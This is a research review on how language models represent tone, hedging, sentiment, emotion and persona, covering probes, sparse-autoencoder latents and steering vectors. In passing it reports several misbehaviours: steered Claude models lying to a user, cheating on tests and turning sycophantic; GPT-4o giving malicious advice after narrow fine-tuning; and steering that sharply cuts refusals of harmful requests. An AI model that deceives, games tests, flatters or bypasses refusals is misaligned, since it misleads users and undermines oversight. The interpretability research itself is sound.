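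Because every comparison is within a single question, question difficulty can't explain the direction. But the instructions differ between the high and low cases, so the direction may partly represent having read an instruction to sound confident.

A direction computed from mathematics problems also changed stated confidence on TriviaQA. In Llama 3.1 8B, it moved the average from 24% down to 6% or up to 77%, depending on its sign. In Qwen2.5 7B, the same range of strengths only moved the average between 53% and 64%. Miao and Ungar scaled their intervention to the size of the model's activations, so activation size may not fully explain why Qwen also responded weakly to the hedging direction.

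They also trained linear probes on Qwen to predict its stated confidence and its accuracy. On new questions, the probes explained 85% of the variance in confidence and 55% of the variance in accuracy. The two probes' weights were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. But the result depends on which vectors one compares. The difference-in-means vectors for confidence and accuracy had a cosine similarity of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence together.

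*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also finds more than one kind of confidence in a single activation. In Gemma 3 27B, the activation just before the answer predicted both the model's stated confidence and a separate, calibrated measure of its confidence. It predicted each measure much better than the other measure did. This would be hard to explain if the activation encoded confidence only as a single scale from sure to unsure.

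These studies support the linear encoding of stated confidence, but they are only indirect evidence about hedging. For example, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports steering stated confidence after using GPT-4o mini to check that none of the answers contained words like "maybe" or "perhaps". Because of this check, the resulting directions can't be detectors of hedging words, but they also provide little evidence about how a model chooses those words.

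Steering can also overcorrect a model's confidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), steering models away from an overconfidence direction brought their stated confidence closer to their accuracy. In most settings, moderate steering worked best, and stronger steering either brought no further gain or made the match worse.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) computes one steering vector for stated confidence and another for confidence based on answer probabilities, then removes from each the part that overlaps with the other. To study hedging, researchers could similarly remove the abstention direction from the hedging direction and test whether the remainder still makes models say "I think".

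### Hedging in text the model reads

Goodfire's polite-hedging label describes text that a model reads. The direction found by Ji and colleagues comes from questions that contain no hedging, so it predicts whether the model is about to express doubt. Recognising hedges and producing them can be separate abilities, so a direction that predicts a model's own hedging may not help find a hedged email.

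Among studies of text that a model reads, the closest to a direct test of hedging is *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components* (Tsujimura and Tagade, 2025), which studies assertiveness, roughly the opposite of hedging. Tsujimura and Tagade fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to predict human ratings of how assertive 645 texts were. Activations for texts with high and low ratings differed most in layers 5 and 6. Activations for the most assertive texts formed two clusters, which Tsujimura and Tagade labelled "emotional" and "logical" with help from ChatGPT's summaries.

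They then removed a vector for each cluster. Removing the emotional vector made the predictions worse for many kinds of text, while removing the logical one mainly affected logical, highly assertive texts. This suggests assertiveness may have at least two components, such as forceful feeling and the use of evidence, and one direction would not capture both.

But the evidence is limited, because only 25 texts counted as highly assertive and fine-tuning may have created the structure by training the model to predict the ratings. Forceful arguments also differ from mild ones in more than their hedges. Tsujimura and Tagade found that expressions of certainty partly overlapped with the logical cluster and had little influence on the predictions.

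Researchers could easily test whether the two kinds of hedging share a direction. They could project activations for unhedged sentences, such as "The museum is open", and hedged ones, such as "I wouldn't bet the house on it", onto the direction that predicts hedging in a model's own output. If the hedged sentences scored higher, even without familiar cue words, the model would be using similar representations for doubt in its input and doubt in its upcoming output.

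### SAE latents for uncertainty

SAE studies of uncertainty have mostly examined the model's own uncertainty. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B four-option multiple-choice questions. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of a model's probabilities for the four options. To separate uncertainty from error, they compared correct answers given with high and low confidence, then compared correct and incorrect answers given with high confidence.

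In Llama, 700 latents were more active only when the model was unsure, 255 only when it was wrong, and 102 in both cases. Some of the uncertainty latents were important to performance, and switching off a single one in the last layer reduced accuracy by 10 percentage points. Switching off 55 of the 102 latents linked to both uncertainty and error reduced average entropy from 0.82 to 0.21 and slightly increased accuracy, from 61.9% to 63.0%.

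So latents can affect a model's confidence in its answer. But in this experiment the model only chose one of four letters, so its answers could not include hedging. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the latents may also respond to a question's difficulty or subject.

Cho and colleagues studied latents associated with hedging language in GPT-2, but they tested whether the latents predict correctness. The correlations were weak, at most 0.238. The latents may still detect hedging well, since people and models often hedge true claims and state false ones with confidence.

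No one seems to have published a comparison of an SAE latent for hedging with a direction computed from hedged and plain examples. The nearest evidence is from AxBench, where latents chosen by their labels were much worse than difference-in-means directions at detecting other concepts. Researchers could start with Goodfire's polite-hedging latent, compute a direction from hedged and plain sentences at the same layer of Llama 3.3 70B, and run the four-way test of hedging and cue words on both. If the direction succeeded where the latent failed, hedging would be linearly encoded at that layer, and the latent's label would be misleading. If both failed, researchers could try a linear probe, which might still succeed.

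## What do direct tests of tone, style and persona show?

Researchers have run more direct tests of sentiment, emotion and sarcasm than of hedging, and have found directions for all three that change what a model writes. It is less clear whether one direction covers a property in every kind of text, or whether a direction for an emotion also represents the tone that expresses it.

### Sentiment in small models

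Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) ran the oldest of these tests, reported in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, on GPT-2 and Pythia models with at most 2.8 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. They wrote short film reviews from a template, in which a speaker either found a film "incredible" and enjoyed it or found it "horrible" and hated it. They then used the activations on the adjectives to compute a sentiment direction in five ways. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another, and of at most 0.02 with a random direction. The difference-in-means direction and the probe weights had a similarity of 0.99, although these two methods can produce quite different directions.

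To test whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues replaced only the part of the activation that lies along it, taking the new value from a text with the opposite sentiment. They counted how often this reversed the prediction of Pythia 1.4B:

| Direction | Template reviews | Phrases from real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for its effect on the output | 100% | 53.5% |
| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
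| Difference in means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

All of these directions came from the template. The right-hand column shows that they carry over to real writing, but with much less effect. Giving the best method two dimensions instead of one lowered its success rate on real reviews to 49.0%, and giving it three lowered it to 39.4%, perhaps because the extra dimensions fitted quirks of the template.

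Negation helps test whether the direction merely detects unpleasant words. In "You never fail", "fail" is negative but the sentence is not. Across 27 examples like this, the projection at the negated word changed sign between the first and tenth layers of GPT-2 small in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method. The museum sentences that combined doubt with negation posed the same kind of problem. The early layers represent the word itself, and its contribution to the sentence's sentiment becomes linearly readable only in later layers.

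Tigges and colleagues also found that the models store a summary of the text's sentiment on tokens with no sentiment of their own, such as commas. Pythia lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying real reviews when they removed the sentiment direction everywhere, and 36% when they removed it only at commas. This makes it more plausible that some latents active on punctuation respond to the tone of the preceding text.

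Sentiment is only partly a matter of tone, though. "The film is not worth your time" and "I want those two hours of my life back" give the same verdict in very different tones. These experiments don't test whether the sentiment direction distinguishes them.

### Latents for praise, sarcasm and bad characters

Tigges and colleagues started with labelled texts and looked for a direction. With an SAE, researchers can instead start with a latent, label it and then steer with it to see whether the model's behaviour fits the label. Templeton and colleagues did this in 2024 for several latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they set the "sycophantic praise" latent to five times its highest observed value, the model heaped praise on a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". With a latent for secrecy at the same strength, the model planned in its scratchpad to lie to the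 user. When asked to forget a word, the model normally claimed to have done so, but it answered accurately when they turned up a latent for openness and honesty.

These are single examples, at strengths the model would never reach by itself. They also involve exaggerated flattery, which is quite different from a chatbot agreeing that a weak business plan sounds promising. For example, the passages that most activate the praise latent include "Oh, yes, your Czarness, all great and powerful one".

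Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, ran a more systematic test on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can make it malicious in general. One of their models, trained on incorrect advice about cars, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. To find out what had changed, they used an SAE with 2.1 million latents and selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after such training. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these and kept the ten that were most effective at producing malicious answers while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent. Steering the misaligned models in the opposite directions made them less malicious.

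They worked out what the ten latents represented only afterwards, by reading examples and using a language model to write descriptions. The strongest latent was for a "toxic persona", active on speech by morally questionable characters. Three were for sarcasm: one in long passages of bad advice, one in reported speech and one in fiction. Others were for understatement, scathing reviews and first-person narrative. Nearly all the descriptions are about manner or character rather than topic.

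This is the best case so far of latents that have abstract labels and were also tested causally. But the test was for malice, and most of the labels are about something else. Showing that a latent makes GPT-4o malicious doesn't show that it makes the model sarcastic. The researchers also measured how often answers were satirical or absurd, which gives some evidence about sarcasm. The "sarcasm in fiction" latent had the strongest influence on how often this happened. It was also more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice, which gave more satirical or absurd answers, though that comparison used only one training run for each dataset.

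Wang and colleagues also report that these latents are active on words with no obvious connection to the concept, unlike latents that respond to a fixed set of expressions. That is encouraging, but it comes from reading examples, not from a test with the cue words removed. In chatbot conversations, the three sarcasm latents were most active on instructions to be a sarcastic assistant. Anyone using them to search for sarcastic answers could therefore find requests for sarcasm instead, just as the search for brief responses found requests for brevity.

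Wang and colleagues chose the ten latents from a dictionary of 2.1 million because of their effects. These latents show that GPT-4o has some directions for sarcasm and persona, but we can't use them to estimate how common such latents are.

### Emotion and the tone that expresses it

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive work on a tone-like property, uses vectors computed from average activations instead of SAE latents. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To get each emotion's vector, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the main directions along which emotionally neutral text varies.

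These vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, and only the dose varies between prompts. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was much more active at a dangerous dose of 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg. When a user mentioned *not* feeling an emotion, the vector for that emotion was active on the emotion word in the early layers but close to zero by the late ones, much as happened with sentiment in GPT-2.

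In the Tylenol example, the user's message is cheerful, but the "terrified" vector is active because the situation is alarming. Someone who used the vector to find frightened messages would retrieve this one, so an emotion vector does not detect the tone of a message.

Similarly, when a model writes, a direction can have a large effect on its behaviour without changing its tone. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude programming tasks whose tests it could pass only by cheating. It cheated about 5% of the time when steered away from the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when steered towards it. Yet in a transcript they examined, the model steered towards "desperate" cheated without any visible sign of desperation. Steering away from "calm" also increased cheating, but there the model did sound agitated, with outbursts in capital letters.

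For sycophancy, tone and behaviour changed together. Across the evaluation, adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic, and subtracting it made Claude less sycophantic but harsher. For example, Claude normally disagrees politely with a user who believes that their paintings predict the future. With the "loving" vector added, it told the user that artists often see what is coming, and with the vector subtracted, it disagreed more bluntly. If warmth and agreement share a direction, a latent labelled "sycophancy" might respond to warmth instead, and would then be active on a kind message that tells the user they are wrong.

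The hedging studies left open whether a model uses the same direction to recognise a property and to produce it, and the emotion vectors help answer this. On the last token of a user's message, the vectors mostly reflect the user's emotion. On the last token before Claude's answer, they reflect the emotion of the answer to come, with a correlation of 0.87. In prompts that called for an answer in a different mood from the message, the readings at the two positions were nearly uncorrelated (0.11). The same vectors therefore represent emotion both in text the model has read and in text it is about to write, but at different tokens. If hedging works this way too, a direction computed from a model's own doubt could also detect doubt in other people's emails.

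### Steering through individual words

Steering can change a model's tone by altering the whole manner of an answer or by making a few words more likely. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, give a reason to suspect the second. They computed difference-in-means directions for 27 emotions in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models, using labelled texts from a public dataset. They then used these directions to derive two axes that psychologists often use to describe emotion, *valence* (unpleasant to pleasant) and *arousal* (calm to excited).

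Steering along the valence and arousal axes changed Llama's answers in the expected directions. On a scale from 1 to 5, valence steering raised the pleasantness of the answers by 0.75 or lowered it by 0.73. Arousal steering raised excitement by 0.50 but lowered it by only 0.16. The axes were not fully independent, since steering valence in either direction also made the text more excited.

Arousal also had a large effect on refusals. Steering the model towards calm raised refusals from 20% to 86% on one set of requests and from 8% to 86% on another. Steering it towards excitement cut refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 5%. Steering along random directions had no systematic effect. Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal affects refusals because refusal words such as "sorry" and "can't" lie in a different part of the valence–arousal plane from words like "sure". Steering makes one group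 of words more likely, and an answer that begins with "Sorry" will usually go on to refuse.

If they are right, a steering experiment can succeed even if the direction doesn't represent the behaviour. The same could be true of tone. A direction that makes "perhaps" more likely will increase hedging, whether or not the model has a general representation of hedging. Steering tests therefore need controls for cue words as much as detection tests do. Their results also depend on how researchers score the output. One measure in this study was a sentiment score based on a dictionary of words, which would rise if steering merely added pleasant vocabulary. Another was a trained model for rating emotion, whose ratings are less easily raised this way but may also depend on vocabulary.

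Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, tried to address this problem for empathy by asking people to judge the results. They first used 64 short dialogues to find where in Llama 3.1 8B an intervention would have the most effect. In one dialogue, someone says that floods have destroyed entire villages, and the reply begins "That's", which can be completed sympathetically with "devastating" or unsympathetically with "fine". They then computed a difference-in-means vector from supportive and neutral examples and added it at the layer and tokens they had identified.

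Three people rated the answers from 1 to 5. Answers from the steered model averaged 3.53, compared with 2.54 without steering, 2.76 when the researchers added the vector at every layer and token, and 2.20 when they told the model how to behave instead. But each condition had only 10 to 46 answers, and the researchers report significant differences from the instructed model and from steering everywhere, not from the unsteered model. Adding a vector at all 32 layers is also a severe change that could damage any answer, so it is not very hard to score higher than that condition.

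Their results for politeness are harder to interpret, because the measure counts expressions such as thanks, apologies and hedges. Chebrolu and colleagues conclude that complex social behaviours are approximately linear directions, but the ratings support only the weaker claim that a vector computed from supportive examples can make answers seem more supportive. The vector might do so mainly by making words like "devastating" more likely, and such words were used to choose where to add it.

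### Why some behaviours resist steering

Average effects also hide many failures. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) measured these failures in Llama 2 7B Chat for 36 behaviours and attitudes, each with 1,000 multiple-choice questions. One question about short-sightedness offers ten dollars now or a hundred dollars in a week. For each behaviour, Braun used 250 questions to compute a difference-in-means direction, which is the mean activation after answers that show the behaviour minus the mean after answers that don't. Braun then steered the model along this direction on 500 new questions.

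On average, steering made the intended answer more likely, but for about a third of the questions it made that answer less likely. This share ranged from 3% for the behaviour that was steered most reliably to 50% for the least.

Two properties of the activations predicted which behaviours would be hard to steer. One was how closely the activation differences from individual pairs of answers aligned in direction. Suppose one behaviour has two pairs, with differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average, the difference-in-means direction, is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. Another behaviour has differences of the same length, (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their average is (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with it, so the difference-in-means direction describes neither pair well.

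Braun's real behaviours varied in the same way, and even the easiest to steer were far from having one shared direction. Their individual differences were typically about twice as long as the average difference, and this ratio rose to more than four for the hardest behaviours. If all the differences for a behaviour had the same length, these ratios would correspond to average similarities of about 0.5 for the easiest behaviours and less than 0.25 for the hardest.

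The other predictor was how far apart the two kinds of answer lay when projected onto the direction. The two groups were clearly separate for easily steered behaviours but overlapped heavily for difficult ones. This overlap means that the difficult behaviours are also hard to read linearly, at least along the difference-in-means direction.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a behaviour's representation is not close to linear. This is a possible explanation, and he offers some support for it. He tried seven ways of prompting the model to produce the examples, including explicit instructions and worked demonstrations. None was clearly best, and the same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer with many of them, so better examples alone don't seem to solve the problem.

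A linear probe might still detect the hard-to-steer behaviours using a different direction. In Braun's plots, linear classifiers separate the two groups almost completely, even for these behaviours. But he plotted the same 1,000 activations he had trained the classifiers on, and each activation has 4,096 numbers, so the separation could be overfitting. Testing the classifiers on new questions would show whether these behaviours are linearly encoded along a direction that averaging misses.

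His behaviours are also choices between stated options, not ways of writing. Sarcasm could be easier to steer than short-sightedness because it affects almost every sentence, or harder because it takes so many forms.

### Directions that change with the setting

A direction that works in one setting may not be the best one in another, even for the same behaviour and model. Braun's seven kinds of prompt gave directions whose cosine similarities ranged from 0.86 down to 0.07 (almost a right angle), yet they worked about equally well on average. So it makes little sense to speak of *the* direction for such a behaviour without saying how it was found. In earlier work cited by Braun, Tan and colleagues found that steering vectors had consistently smaller effects when the prompt contained instructions that were absent from the original examples.

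Emotion directions also depend on the texts used to compute them. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the Claude study on two open models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. For each model, they computed vectors for the same 171 emotions twice, once from stories written by Apertus and once from stories written by Gemma. They then looked for the axis along which the vectors vary most.

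| Highest correlation with human ratings | Apertus's stories | Gemma's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Valence, in Apertus | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Valence, in Gemma | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Arousal, in Apertus | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Arousal, in Gemma | 0.21 | 0.41 |

The valence results are close to the 0.81 that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude, so this part of the finding is not limited to one company's model. The arousal results depended on which model wrote the stories. With only Apertus's stories, neither model appeared to organise emotions by level of excitement. Both models did better with Gemma's stories, so the problem was probably in Apertus's stories, perhaps because Apertus writes about rage and annoyance in much the same way.

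The results also depended on the layer. In Apertus, valence was absent from the main axis in the first half of the network and then appeared quite suddenly. In Gemma, it was strong on that axis early on but, with Apertus's stories, had almost vanished from it by layer 18. Gemma may still have kept the information, because the main axis is only the one along which emotions vary most, and valence could remain perfectly readable along an axis where they vary less. The overall arrangement of Gemma's emotion vectors hardly changed at that point, which suggests that valence did remain readable. But the valence direction often differed considerably from one layer to another. Van der Ben and colleagues did not steer either model, so their results don't show whether the models use these axes.

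The clearest example of a probe failing to generalize comes from the Claude study. Sofroniew and colleagues wanted a probe for what a speaker feels throughout a conversation, including emotions the speaker hides. They trained a linear classifier on artificial dialogues to choose among 15 emotions. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it was right 39% to 83% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. That would usually count as success, but in a large collection of natural documents, the passages that activated the probe most strongly had little discernible emotion. The probe had probably learned patterns specific to the artificial dialogues. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that if Claude represents a speaker's lasting mood, it does so non-linearly or by attending to earlier tokens when needed.

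Tone often belongs to a speaker or a whole document, but the ordinary emotion vectors follow the emotion of the current or upcoming phrase. A model might therefore linearly encode whether a sentence is bitter without linearly encoding whether its writer is.

### Circles, spirals and clusters

Some features are known not to lie along a single direction. Lee and colleagues report in their survey that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on a circle, and that several models represent numbers on a spiral when adding. A circle suits the days because Sunday is next to Monday, and no weighted sum could rise steadily from Monday to Sunday while giving those two days similar values.

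Whether a text is about a particular day can be linearly encoded even if the seven days form a circle. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, projecting them onto Tuesday's direction gives 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and less for the rest, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Tuesday from every other day. The label "Tuesday" on a latent could therefore be exactly right, even though "which day it is" isn't linearly encoded.

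Emotions also form a rough circle. When Sun and colleagues projected their 27 emotion directions onto the valence–arousal plane, joy lay opposite sadness, and excited emotions lay apart from calm ones. The distances from the centre varied, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of their average in Llama's best layer. This arrangement is consistent with linear encoding, because its two dimensions are two properties, valence and arousal, each with its own direction.

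A weighted combination of several principal components (the main directions of variation) had a correlation of 0.87 with the arousal ratings of the 27 emotions. The best single component reached only 0.54. Since a weighted combination of directions is itself a direction, the lower figure shows only that arousal is not one of the main axes. A greater worry is that the arousal direction generalised poorly. On 44,728 English words, its correlation with human ratings was just 0.23, compared with 0.71 for valence, although Sun and colleagues reasonably point out that isolated words give little indication of arousal.

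Two findings are better candidates for a tone that needs several directions. GPT-4o's three sarcasm latents have decoder directions that are more alike than expected by chance but far from identical. They could be parts of one sarcasm direction that the SAE has split by context, or three separate things that people call sarcasm. The same question applies to the "emotional" and "logical" components found in a study of assertiveness. Neither finding shows that several directions succeed where a single one fails, and none of these studies has found a tone on a curve. That may be because few people have looked, since sarcasm lacks the obvious structure that days and numbers have.

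The survey's table lists all its tone-like properties as linearly represented. They include sentiment, political perspective, and, from a study by Agarwal and others, pessimism and sycophancy. In another entry, researchers found linear representations in GPT-J and OLMo 7B for relations between words that often occur together, such as countries and their capitals, but none for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. If the same is true of styles, everyday politeness is much more likely to be linearly encoded than the dry understatement of a court judgment.

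Several latents can also represent one property together. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, in work from a 2024 research programme, looked for latents in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B that are active together more often than chance would predict. One group in Gemma is active on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. A central latent is active in all of these phrases, and there are others for "one of", "some of" and "all of". The "some of" latent is more active than the "all of" latent in "many of", and less active in "almost all of". The balance between the two gives a position on a scale, so a separate latent for every amount is unnecessary.

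Hedging could be encoded this way, since it also comes in degrees. The word "probably" might activate both a latent for confident wording and one for doubtful wording, and we would have to compare the two activations to tell how hedged the sentence is. Clarke and colleagues give no example involving tone, and they found that such groups of latents become smaller and rarer in larger dictionaries.

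### What an approximate direction can do

A single direction can be enough to read a property that the model represents along a curve. Suppose a model represents enthusiasm on a quarter of a circle, with the least enthusiastic texts at (1, 0) and the most enthusiastic at (0, 1). The dot product with (−1, 1) rises steadily along the curve, from −1 to 1. A linear probe could therefore rank every text correctly, and its ranking would not show that the representation is curved.

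Steering is more sensitive to the curve than probing is. Adding half of (−1, 1) to a flat text moves it to (0.5, 0.5), inside the curve, and adding twice (−1, 1) moves it to (−1, 2), far outside. No real text lies at either point, so the model has to continue from an activation unlike any it processed in training. This could explain why steering sometimes fails for properties that probes detect well.

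An experiment in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) is consistent with this picture but does not confirm it. All three blinded raters judged that steering along an axis from anger to joy changed the emotional tone as intended. The text stayed fluent when steered towards joy but became garbled profanity when steered towards anger. To test whether the straight path caused this, the researchers also steered towards anger through a neutral point. The words were better formed, but the raters still found the text incoherent.

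The failures Braun found therefore count against steering more than against linear reading, except where the two kinds of answer also overlapped along the direction. A direction can also be useful without capturing everything about a property. When Tigges and colleagues removed Pythia's sentiment direction, the model lost about three quarters of its above-chance accuracy on film reviews.
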